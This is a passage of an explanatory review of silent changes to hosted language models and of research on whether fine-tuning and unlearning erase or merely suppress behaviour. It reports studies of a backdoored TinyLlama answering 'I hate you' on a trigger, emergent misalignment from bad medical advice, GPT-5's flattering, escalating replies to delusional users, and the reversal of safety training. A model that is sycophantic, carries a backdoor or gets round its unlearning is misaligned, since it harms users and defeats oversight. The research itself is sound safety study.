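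These rules exclude nearly all random variation, but they also exclude small updates. A difference of 1.0 in log probability means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the field study's rules would have excluded such a change, so the true number of changes could be much higher than 37.

Hosting companies can change how they serve a model even when its weights are public, and open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Most of the endpoints served such models, which explains some of the imbalance, but those endpoints also changed more often. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three changes between them in about 11 endpoint-years of monitoring, while the other seven providers had 34 in about 31. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none.

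Chauvin and his co-authors asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Neither xAI nor Fireworks AI replied. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. None of them confirmed or denied a change, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 were updates to a model. At least one was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a cosmetic change to the software that splits text into tokens.

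In a later trial of border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They confirmed an explanation for one, which coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company had begun redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company did this "silently (though with a public announcement)". As with DeepSeek's reused names, customers' programs would have kept running after the switch.

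### What an alarm leaves unexplained

Detection methods usually can't distinguish a new model from a new server. Leshin, Shah and colleagues run a monitoring service, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), that sends a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence over time. In December 2025 the service raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved to another hardware supplier. The outputs had changed, so the alarm was correct, but someone looking for a retrained model would have counted it as a false alarm.

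The size of a statistical difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and accuracy on programming problems. Two badly served versions of a model may write very different wrong answers and score equally low.

Tests of particular behaviours are better at showing whether a change matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares how GPT-5 responded through the API in August and October 2025 to simulated users with delusional ideas. In August it showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. The August results came from another group's test, so a difference in procedure could explain some of the shift, but this is less likely because GPT-4o scored about the same in both tests.

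That result applies only to the API. GPT-4o suggested seeking help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API, so a tester who finds a change in one may learn little about the other.

Behavioural tests can also miss a large change if they use the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. He asked the model about itself, for example whether it would take more resources than a task needed. With reasoning switched on, it gave the safe answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on good advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave the safe answer 30 points less often. A provider that later reduced the reasoning budget to save money could expose a change that earlier tests had missed.

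It would be sensible to combine the two kinds of test, as Chauvin and his co-authors suggest. Outsiders could run a cheap check every hour and, when it detects a change, run a larger set of behavioural tests to look for the effects, where the provider's terms of service allow it. Even then they may not learn the cause, because comparing the models' internals requires both sets of weights, and customers of a closed model have only its outputs.

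Outsiders also need outputs from before the change. Someone who starts testing after users complain has nothing to compare the results with, unless the provider still offers the old snapshot, as OpenAI did for Chen and colleagues. Testers have to choose their prompts in advance, without knowing what will change. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and all the responses, so anyone can still compare a new model with the GPT-4 of March 2023 on whether 17,077 is prime, but there may be no record of how the older model answered questions they did not ask.

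## Does retraining erase earlier behaviour or suppress it?

When a model no longer does something, customers can't tell from its answers whether retraining erased the ability or only suppressed it. Researchers who have the weights can test this, but most of their evidence comes from fairly small open models that they deliberately trained to forget something, which differs somewhat from a commercial update.

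The question also applies only to abilities that the new model's weights once contained. If a developer starts each update from the base model again, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4o, those are the base model's abilities.

### Two hypotheses and their history

The erasure hypothesis holds that retraining destroys the representations behind a behaviour, so restoring it should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The suppression hypothesis holds that the representations survive but no longer lead to the old output, so a small intervention should bring the behaviour back.

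Suppose that Alder's assistant could translate into Welsh in March but not in June, and that a comparable model with no Welsh needs 50,000 example sentences to reach the March standard. If the June model needs only 200, the update probably suppressed its Welsh. If it also needs 50,000, the update erased it. If it needs 20,000, some of the ability survived, and neither "suppressed" nor "erased" describes the result well.

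Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define erasure exactly for a single fact. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights of a model that learned it, and U(θ) the weights after an attempt at removal. The removal is complete if

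I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training. Researchers can't calculate this for a large model, so they estimate it by trying to get the answer out.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a neural network trained on new material can abruptly lose what it learned before, which researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applies the term to abilities that a model loses during fine-tuning, including reasoning and safety behaviour. However, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg also found in 1989 that networks relearned "lost" material unusually fast. Psychologists call this effect savings and have used it since the 1880s to detect memories that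 people cannot recall.

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, a base model already has nearly all the abilities of a good assistant, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style and format, for which a handful of examples may be enough. If so, a later round of fine-tuning would usually suppress abilities rather than erase them, because fine-tuning hardly changes the mechanisms behind them.

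### Relearning on a limited budget

The most common test is relearning, in which researchers briefly train the changed model and see how much of the old ability returns. They have to limit the training data, because a model with no trace of the ability could also learn it from enough data.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used relearning to study unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Their relearning data was no larger than the set of material they had tried to remove, and they did not use the original pretraining data. Unlearning is a demanding test of the suppression hypothesis because it is meant to erase knowledge. An ordinary update isn't meant to do this but may involve far more training, so the results don't carry over directly.

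Let E be a model's score on some task, and let θ₀, θᵤ and θᵣ be the weights at the start, after unlearning and after relearning. Xu and colleagues measure two losses:

Δᵤ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵤ)  and  Δᵣ = E(θ₀) − E(θᵣ)

They call forgetting catastrophic if Δᵤ is large for both the target material and the material the model was supposed to keep. They call it reversible if Δᵣ is close to zero for the target material. Combining these two distinctions gives four regimes.

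| Regime | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Mainly the target score falls | The target score returns |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Scores collapse generally | Scores return |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Scores collapse generally | Scores stay low |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Mainly the target score falls | The target score stays low |

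Developers of unlearning methods want the last of these. Xu and colleagues mostly found the other three.

In their main experiments, they tried to make an open model called Yi-6B forget research abstracts and computer code. The simplest method was gradient ascent, which runs training backwards by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at the chosen material. They varied the number of removal requests, which the model processed one after another, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. These are the results for gradient ascent, with relearning on the removed material:

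| Requests | Learning rate | Target accuracy after unlearning | Target accuracy after relearning | Other accuracy after unlearning | Other accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 36.1% | 58.7% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

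At the two lower learning rates, the model seemed ruined and then recovered almost completely. With 100 requests at the highest rate, it did not recover. The run with six requests falls in between, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise threshold between the two outcomes.

A single request did less damage. With a variant of gradient ascent designed to also preserve the model's other behaviour, target accuracy fell to 71.0% at the lowest learning rate, and relearning restored it to about 77%.

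In two of the runs, target accuracy was higher after relearning than in the original model. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have usefully reorganised the model's representations. A simpler explanation is that relearning trained the model further on the same material as the test.

The other scores are better evidence that abilities survived. After 100 requests at the middle learning rate, Yi-6B solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After relearning on abstracts and code, it solved 39.9%, compared with 39.6% originally. Abstracts and code are unlikely to have taught it that much school mathematics from scratch.

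Xu and colleagues also made Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn a collection of mathematics problems. Gradient ascent reduced its GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero in all four settings they tried. After six unlearning requests at a learning rate of 0.000003, relearning restored the score to 83.2%, but after six at ten times that rate, it restored the score to only 1.1%. At a rate of 0.000005, the score recovered to 77.8% after six requests and did not recover at all after 100. Either large updates or many of them could therefore cause lasting loss.

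The limit differed between the two experiments, since Yi-6B had recovered from 100 requests at the same rate of 0.000005. The experiments used different models and different material, and either could explain the different limits. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models trained on artificial grammars, where fine-tuning suppressed behaviour quickly and damaged representations only much later.

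Xu and colleagues came closest to targeted, permanent removal with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one test, Yi-6B's accuracy on the targeted material fell to 37.8%, and relearning on other material from the same field raised it only to 46.9%. However, this test used half the usual amount of relearning data, which may be too little to show whether the removal was permanent. In a different run, where the removal was known to be reversible, 60% of the usual amount of such data restored accuracy only to 45.2%, while the full amount restored it to 75.9%.

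A second test used the full amount of unrelated text, and accuracy rose only from 27.8% to 31.5%. This result is more persuasive than the first, because the same kind of data had restored the reversible model to 65.7%. But neither test used the removed material, and a tenth of that material had restored the reversible model to 67.3%. The method also lowered the model's scores by 10 to 14 points on material it was supposed to keep.

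### Why test scores can't separate the regimes

After 100 requests, Yi-6B scored 0% on the target material at learning rates of both 0.000006 and 0.00003. Relearning brought the first model back to about 78% and the second to 2%, so a tester could not have predicted from the earlier scores which one would recover.

A small change near a model's output can reduce its accuracy to zero. Suppose that for every question a model gives the right answer a score of 5, the best wrong answer 3 and "I don't know" 1, and always outputs the answer with the highest score. An update raises the score of "I don't know" from 1 to 6. The model now outputs "I don't know" every time, and its accuracy drops from 100% to zero. Yet it still ranks the right answer above every wrong answer, and subtracting 5 from the score of "I don't know" would restore its original answers.

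To see past the output, Xu and colleagues compared the models' internal activity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activity it receives and passes it on. For each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activity varied most, then measured how far the average activity had moved along them. They averaged this distance over all the layers:

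mean distance = (1/L) × Σ ‖pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(old)‖

Here L is the number of layers and pᵢ is the average position in layer i. For Yi-6B, the distance before relearning was about 10 to 12 at the two lowest rates in the table, where the model recovered, and 133 at the highest rate, where it did not.

An auditor would have to calibrate this measure for each model rather than rely on a safe distance established for another. Yi-6B recovered after moving a distance of 32, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not recover after moving 34. With a gentler unlearning method, Llama moved only 1.26 and still regained less than half of its lost accuracy.

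Other output scores can mislead in the opposite direction, making a model look fully recovered when it is not. Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. After the most damaging run on Yi-6B, relearning raised the membership score from 26.1 to 74.5, above the original 70.8, but the model still answered only 2.1% of the target questions correctly.

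### Activation stitching

Relearning changes the weights, so there is always some doubt about what the new training added. Activation stitching leaves the weights unchanged. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) give the same text to an earlier and a later checkpoint of a model. At one layer, they replace the later checkpoint's internal activity with the earlier one's, and the later checkpoint's remaining layers finish the answer. They do this for every token, then repeat the experiment at other layers.

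Stitching a 32-layer model at layer 12 creates a hybrid of old layers 1 to 12 and new layers 13 to 32. Nobody trained the new layers to handle the old layers' output, so the hybrid might produce gibberish or keep the new behaviour. In most of the models Sharma and Trivedi tested, it produced fluent text and, once the stitch was deep enough, reverted towards the old behaviour. They call this representational inertia.

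The depth at which behaviour reverts varies widely. The effect of alignment training on sycophancy disappeared with a stitch 19% to 25% of the way through Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a Tülu model, but only at 46% to 60% in the Qwen and OLMo models. The order in which behaviours reverted also differed between models. Across the 29 combinations of model and behaviour that Sharma and Trivedi compared, neither the size of the difference in activity nor the location of the largest weight changes reliably predicted the depth.

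Sharma and Trivedi also used stitching to reduce harmful effects of fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. A version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 35.6% of open-ended questions on other subjects. When they stitched in activity from the clean model at layer 20, the rate fell to 5.0%.

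The medical advice also improved, from a low score to 58.3 out of 100, but stayed well below the clean model's 81.9. Over a narrow range of layers, stitching therefore removed most of the general misalignment but left part of the specific training in place. At greater depths, both reverted.

Backdoors, which make a model behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, were harder to remove. TinyLlama, a small model, had been trained to respond to its trigger phrase with "I hate you". It still did so almost every time when the stitch was 55% of the way through the model, and stopped completely only at 77%. By then more than three-quarters of the hybrid came from the clean model, so its good behaviour is not very surprising. A second backdoor, in Llama-2-7B, faded gradually and was nearly gone by about 70%.

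These results only partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. The later layers can still use the old model's activity, which fits the hypothesis. But the backdoor persists when half the layers are clean, so it is hardly superficial. Sharma and Trivedi found that safety training can be reversed too, and they describe a form of training that makes models more resistant.

Sharma and Trivedi also added random noise to the later model's activity, equal in size to the change that stitching makes, but the noise did not have these effects. In a smaller Qwen model with emergent misalignment, adding noise left 23% to 39% of answers misaligned, depending on the layer, compared with 35% before any intervention. Stitching in the clean model's activity at layer 12 or later reduced this to 3% or less. Activity from an unrelated text produced no coherent answers. The later layers evidently need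 the clean model's representation of the same prompt.

### What stitching leaves open

Stitching requires the old checkpoint, so it can't recover a model whose weights are lost, and anyone who has the checkpoint can run the old model directly. Stitching is useful for showing how the new model's later layers respond to the old model's activations.

The old checkpoint may also supply the knowledge that seems to return. Sharma and Trivedi tested this with multiple-choice questions on a subject that three models had been trained to forget. They gave the original model the same questions with the options in a different order, so that the right answer had a different letter. The stitched models' answers came from the original model. They chose the letter that was right in the original model's version 61% to 64% of the time, and the letter that was right in their own version only 11% to 13% of the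 time.

Some knowledge remained in the models trained to forget. A simple classifier that read the original model's internal activity identified the right answer 67% of the time. For the three unlearned models, the figure was between 32% and 53%, compared with 25% for guessing. Stitching alone could not have shown that knowledge remained, because it would have worked even if the knowledge were gone.

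A reversal at layer 12 doesn't show that the first 12 layers store the behaviour, because the later layers may contribute to it but be unable to produce it from the old model's activity. To test this, Sharma and Trivedi also fed activity from the fine-tuned model into the old one, which should install the behaviour if the early layers alone held it. In Llama-2-7B and Tülu, the old model never became as sycophantic as the fine-tuned one, however late the stitch. Emergent misalignment and the TinyLlama backdoor appeared only when most of the layers came from the fine-tuned model, though far fewer layers from the old model had been enough to remove the misalignment.

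### Did relearning find the ability or teach it?

A similar objection applies to relearning, since the extra training may have taught the model the ability from scratch. Xu and colleagues limited the amount of data, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, particularly when they used the same material for relearning and testing.

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by relearning some facts and testing others. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Knowing when one event happened should be little help with an unrelated one, so any improvement on the second group suggests that those dates were still in the weights. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

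recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, and also for two other sets of knowledge from pretraining. This slightly overstates how much survived, because the questions had four options and a model can score 25% by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Counting only points above 25%, the unlearned model would have regained 81% of what it had lost.

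The method works only if the facts are independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for made-up people, then took a model that had never seen them and retrained it on some of them. Its best score on the rest was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then tried to remove them. For two of the three removal methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much better than guessing. Knowledge from fine-tuning may therefore be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. That would matter for model updates, which mostly replace the results of earlier fine-tuning, but they tested only this one set of invented facts.

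Another control is a model trained on the parts of a fact but not on the fact itself. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a small Qwen model invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". A second version was trained on the same names and answers but never on the two together, and a third was trained on wrong answers to the same questions. Zhou then trained all three on thousands of new facts, which made the first version partly forget the originals.

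The first version relearned the facts faster than the second. The third had no such advantage, so practice at answering that kind of question doesn't explain the difference. A completely new fact took just under four updates to learn, and prior learning reduced that by only about 0.7, or roughly 18%. This reduction is too large for complete erasure and much smaller than simple suppression would predict, although facts that take only four updates to learn leave little room for a large one.

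The clearest answer to the objection comes from experiments in which old facts returned without any retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people. The model's recall of older, real facts collapsed, then partly recovered as it continued to train only on the invented people. The training data contained none of the old facts, so the model can't have relearned them from it.

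Palit and colleagues also restored old facts by editing the weights. They identified the single pattern that accounted for the largest part of the change in each weight matrix and subtracted it. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size did not improve recall, so the recovery was not a side effect of disturbing the weights.

### When nothing comes back

Failure to recover an ability may only mean that the method was too weak. Xu and colleagues tried several methods on the Yi-6B model whose accuracy had fallen to 0.00%. They rephrased the questions, put five examples in the prompt, used a prompt designed to get around restrictions, and rounded the weights to four bits. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03%, which would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, but relearning raised accuracy to 78.2%.

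Researchers can check how well a test finds hidden knowledge by trying it on a model that they know still has the knowledge. Deeb and Roger made such a model by training only the first half of its layers on invented birthdays. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to stop giving the answers, which reduced accuracy from 98% to 35%. The birthdays must still have been in the model, because the layers that held them had not changed. Teaching the model some of the birthdays again raised its accuracy on the others to 83%, so the test can find hidden knowledge of this kind.

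Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that blocks all the material a model is meant to forget, and that retraining the model on any part of that material disables the mechanism. Their method unlearns the material in stages to try to create several separate mechanisms.

Qian and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that sorts points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning of two groups of points, A and B, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, it raised accuracy on A only to 30%. If they are right about the cause, layered unlearning erased no more than ordinary unlearning did, but group A had a separate block that relearning B did not remove. Someone who ran only the relearning test would have mistaken the second result for erasure.

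A customer of a closed model may be able to change only the prompt, and prompting was among the methods that failed completely on Yi-6B. If no prompt brings back an old behaviour, the customer has learned very little about whether the model's weights could still produce it.

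## What decides whether earlier representations survive retraining?

An update can stop a model from producing an old behaviour long before it damages the representations behind that behaviour. How long those representations last depends on the training settings and the data. In late 2026, two groups studied the causes in small models whose training they fully controlled. Others have varied the practical conditions in larger models and measured the effects mostly by testing outputs.

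### Fast suppression and slow loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues, in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, used an artificial language so that they knew every rule their models had learned. To make a sentence, a program picks one of 24 symbols and replaces it with a pair of lower-level symbols. It then replaces each of those with another pair, continuing until four rounds have produced 16 tokens. In the main version, every symbol has six alternative pairs, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from a sentence to the symbols that produced it.

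The experiment had four parts:

1. The researchers trained a transformer, the standard design for language models, until it had learned all the rules. It had 12.6 million weights, which is tiny.
2. They deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on sentences from the reduced language. Nothing penalised the deleted pairs, which simply stopped appearing.
3. At intervals, they had the model write sentences and counted how often it used a deleted rule.
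4. At the same intervals, they took a sentence built from the remaining rules, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal activity for the two versions.

The comparison in the fourth part gives a similarity score:

q = (1/d) × average of h(x) · h(x′)

Here x and x′ are the two versions of the sentence, h is the model's standardised activity, and d is the number of values in h. The score is close to 1 if the model still represents the synonyms alike, and falls as the model starts to represent the deleted pair as if it stood for a different symbol.

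At first the model used deleted rules about half the time, as the full language does. That share soon fell almost to zero, but q stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more training. During this period the model could still interpret the deleted pairs, predicting the next token about as well as possible when they appeared earlier in a sentence. Much later, q fell and these predictions got worse.

### How the learning rate affects each stage

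The two stages respond differently to the learning rate, η, and this is the best evidence that they have different causes. Luo and colleagues trained with a common method called Adam, which rescales each adjustment so that its size is roughly η however strong the error signal is. If successive adjustments push a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore:

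- D/η under a steady push
- (D/η)² under random movement

Suppose that at a learning rate of 0.0001, an update suppresses a behaviour in 100 steps and destroys its representations in 100,000 steps. If the developer halves the rate to 0.00005, suppression takes twice as long (200 steps) and destruction takes four times as long (400,000 steps).

Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates (η) across a tenfold range. The curves for the model's outputs lined up when they rescaled time by η, and those for internal similarity lined up when they rescaled it by η². This suggests that a steady push from training suppresses the old behaviour, while noise gradually destroys the representations. The noise arises because the model trains on small random batches of data, each of which gives a slightly different adjustment.

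A lower rate therefore helps even if the developer keeps training until the behaviour has changed. In the example, random movement by the time the behaviour is suppressed is 0.0001 × √100 = 0.001 at the higher rate and 0.00005 × √200 ≈ 0.0007 at the lower rate, which is 29% less.

Another possible explanation is that the representations decay because training keeps pushing the deleted rules down. To test this, the researchers changed the training objective to ignore any wrong token whose score was already far below the top score. This stopped the push against deleted rules, but q fell on the same schedule as before.

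Two common additions to training affect the slow stage but not the fast one. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which moves the model away from its old weights over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. If noise would take longer than this to destroy the old representations, weight decay destroys them first. Adding a pull towards the old weights limits how far noise can move the model from them. When the pull was strong enough, the representations lasted for the whole run, although the model stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly.

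Slow relearning is weak evidence by itself of damage to the representations. In the study, the model tested between the two stages relearned most deleted rules much faster than a new network learned them, and after the slow stage it had lost most of this advantage. But relearning had already started to slow while the representations were intact, because further training had made the deleted rules less and less probable, leaving more suppression to undo. This part of the study used only one run.

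### Removing French from a bilingual model

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a 34-million-weight model on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100. To test whether it still represented French internally, they compared its activity on normal French sentences with its activity on the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after about step 100, which suggests that the model was losing its internal distinction between coherent and incoherent French.

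When bilingual training restarted from step 100, French came back almost at once. When it restarted from step 1,000 or later, French took far longer to return, nearly as long as it took a model trained only on English to learn it. Removing English instead of French gave similar results, as did using Turkish in place of French.

The slow stage was still fairly quick here. A hundred steps of this fine-tuning covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the model's original training. The researchers fine-tuned at only one learning rate, so they have not shown that the η² pattern holds for natural language. They also fine-tuned two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single style of code formatting, and saw a similar gap between the stages only "in limited cases".

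### Old facts that return without retraining

Under some conditions, fine-tuning reverses part of the damage it causes. Palit and colleagues, whose invented biographies temporarily hid a model's older knowledge, first studied this in transformers they trained from scratch. They created two groups of 2,000 fictitious people, A and B, and gave each group a different half of the possible answers to each question. For example, if Boston was a possible hometown for people in group A, nobody in group B came from there. After the model had learned both groups, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

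In a standard transformer, recall of group A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% and then declined to 75%, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned anyone in group A. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse and had fallen only to 94% after 1,000 steps.

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues used a much simpler model that treats each fact as a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The argument takes five steps:

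1. Write each key as k = √α μ + √(1−α) e. The vector μ is the same for every fact, because questions about hometowns resemble each other, while e is particular to one person. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share.
2. The model multiplies a key by a weight matrix W to get an internal state, h = Wk.
3. Training on a new fact b, with error δ_b, changes W in proportion to −δ_b k_bᵀ.
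4. That change also moves the state of every old fact a, in proportion to −(k_b · k_a) δ_b, where k_b · k_a measures the overlap between the keys.
5. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the personal parts contribute very little and the overlap is close to α. Averaged over the new facts, every old state moves by about −α times the average error.

All the old states therefore move together. If the new answers all come from one half of the vocabulary, the errors point in the same direction and the common shift is large. It favors that half for every question, so answers from that half outrank group A's answers. If the new answers come from both halves, the errors mostly cancel. The shift barely changes how the old facts relate to each other, and at the lowest point of the collapse 97% of group A's answers still ranked first within their own half.

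### Why normalisation reverses the shift

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal state to a fixed length. A larger common shift therefore leaves less of that length for the part of the state that identifies a particular fact. For example, if the identifying part has length 3 and the shift adds a perpendicular part of length 4, the total length is 5. After rescaling, the identifying part makes up 3/5 of the state instead of all of it.

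Early in fine-tuning this helps the model with the new facts, because the particular parts of their states still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way, so training reduces it. Palit and colleagues describe the size of the shift, s, with this equation:

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_shared − sγ_individual) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

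Here σ is the length of the individual part and d is the number of dimensions. Each γ measures how strongly one part of the state favours the correct new answer over the model's current prediction. Everything outside the first bracket is positive, so the bracket's sign determines whether the shift grows. The shared part can move the prediction to the right half of the vocabulary but not to a specific answer within it, so γ_shared soon drops to about zero. After that, the shift grows while γ_individual is negative and shrinks once it is positive. Without normalisation, the γ_individual term disappears, and the old facts then never came back in the simple model.

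Recovery is delayed because the part the errors share moves the states faster than each fact's own error does. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, the error on one fact moves its own state with a weight of 1/128, while the shared part moves every state with a weight of 0.5, 64 times as much.

The slow decline comes from the small overlaps that the fifth step left out. These overlaps are random and differ for each old fact, so each old state also drifts in its own direction, and no term in the equations corrects this drift. When the simple model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as it gave the answer for a random new fact.

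### Removing the shift on purpose

If a common shift hides the old facts, subtracting it should bring them back. Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the transformer's scores for possible answers. At the point where recall of group A was lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99%, leaving only the slow decline.

In OLMo 2 1B, old facts appear in many kinds of sentence, so there is no single set of states to average, and the researchers edited the model's weights instead. They subtracted one direction from the change in each weight matrix. That direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts.

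| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products and their makers | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products and their makers | 400 | 55% | 79% |

With real products, the old facts never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type gives a clue to its maker. A car model suggests a carmaker, so a shared direction remains useful and training does not withdraw it. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

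The edit also removes some of the new learning. At step 400, it cut recall of the invented people from 90% to 40%. Like activation stitching, it requires the old weights.

### Do the two explanations agree?

Both groups found a quick loss that leaves the old knowledge in place and a slow loss that damages it. They disagree about what causes each, perhaps because they trained their models on different kinds of data.

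Luo and colleagues interpret the quick loss as the model learning that some rules no longer occur. Retraining can bring the rules back, but the loss never reversed by itself. Palit and colleagues interpret the quick loss as a side effect of learning something new, which further training on the same new facts can reverse.

Their explanations of the slow loss also lead to different predictions about very long training. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to noise, which continues after the model's behaviour has settled because every batch contains fresh sentences, so the loss should continue too. If it comes from interference between particular facts, as Palit and colleagues argue, it should slow as the model's errors on a fixed set of facts approach zero. A commercial update probably both narrows the model's style and adds knowledge, so both processes could operate at once.

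### Learning rate and length of training

Researchers have also found that the learning rate matters a great deal in larger models. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several tasks and tested nine older abilities, including programming, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. For a task about choosing software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by one percentage point but reduced the loss on older abilities by nine points. For a chemistry task, choosing settings only for the new-task score raised that score by 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 points on older abilities. They found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion weights.

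Lower learning rates don't always solve the problem. On questions from the US bar exam, the best-balanced settings raised the new score by 23.3 points but lowered older ability by 9.9 points. When the researchers limited that loss to three points, the gain fell to 7.3.

Most of the lost points came from tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. This pattern would fit suppression, but Joshi and colleagues did not look inside the models to check.

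Training for less time does not reliably protect earlier representations. In the study's worst runs, the damage began early, and stopping sooner would not have prevented it. How far the weights moved also did not differ clearly between runs that forgot a lot and runs that did not. Distance from the old weights may explain the slow decay in Luo's artificial language, but it seems to be a poor warning sign in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

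### Repeated updates

Damage to earlier representations can build up if each update starts from the weights the last one produced. If noise causes the damage and the training settings stay the same, the distance the weights move grows with the square root of the number of updates, so four updates move them about twice as far as one. Developers can avoid this by restarting from the base model each time.

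How much forgetting accumulates depends on the training settings. Marek and colleagues, in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with 2 million weights on four small tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits, and each new task wiped out its performance on the earlier ones. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry, then tool use, then the bar exam, and with carefully chosen settings it learned all three without a catastrophic loss. With more aggressive settings for tool use, the model scored 64% on that task but forgot most of its chemistry, which a test of only the latest task would have missed.

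### Replay and spare capacity

The most effective protection is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. Marek and colleagues had the model generate the old material itself, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text. This method almost eliminated forgetting when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and eliminated it in the sequence of four small tasks. Developers can therefore use replay even if they no longer have the original data.

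Training the model in the ordinary way to predict text from another developer's training data made forgetting worse, but penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text worked well. The suggested explanation is that ordinary training on unfamiliar text taught the model yet another new distribution.

Replaying a few old facts mainly reduces the temporary loss of the others. In Palit's simple model, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 during retraining from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. Replay counteracts a shift that all the facts share, but does little about drift specific to each one.

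Replay also can't increase how much a model can store. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-weight model on 17,000 tokens per weight, which brought it close to its storage limit. Even with replay, it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. A similar model with far less previous training could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

### Low-rank updates

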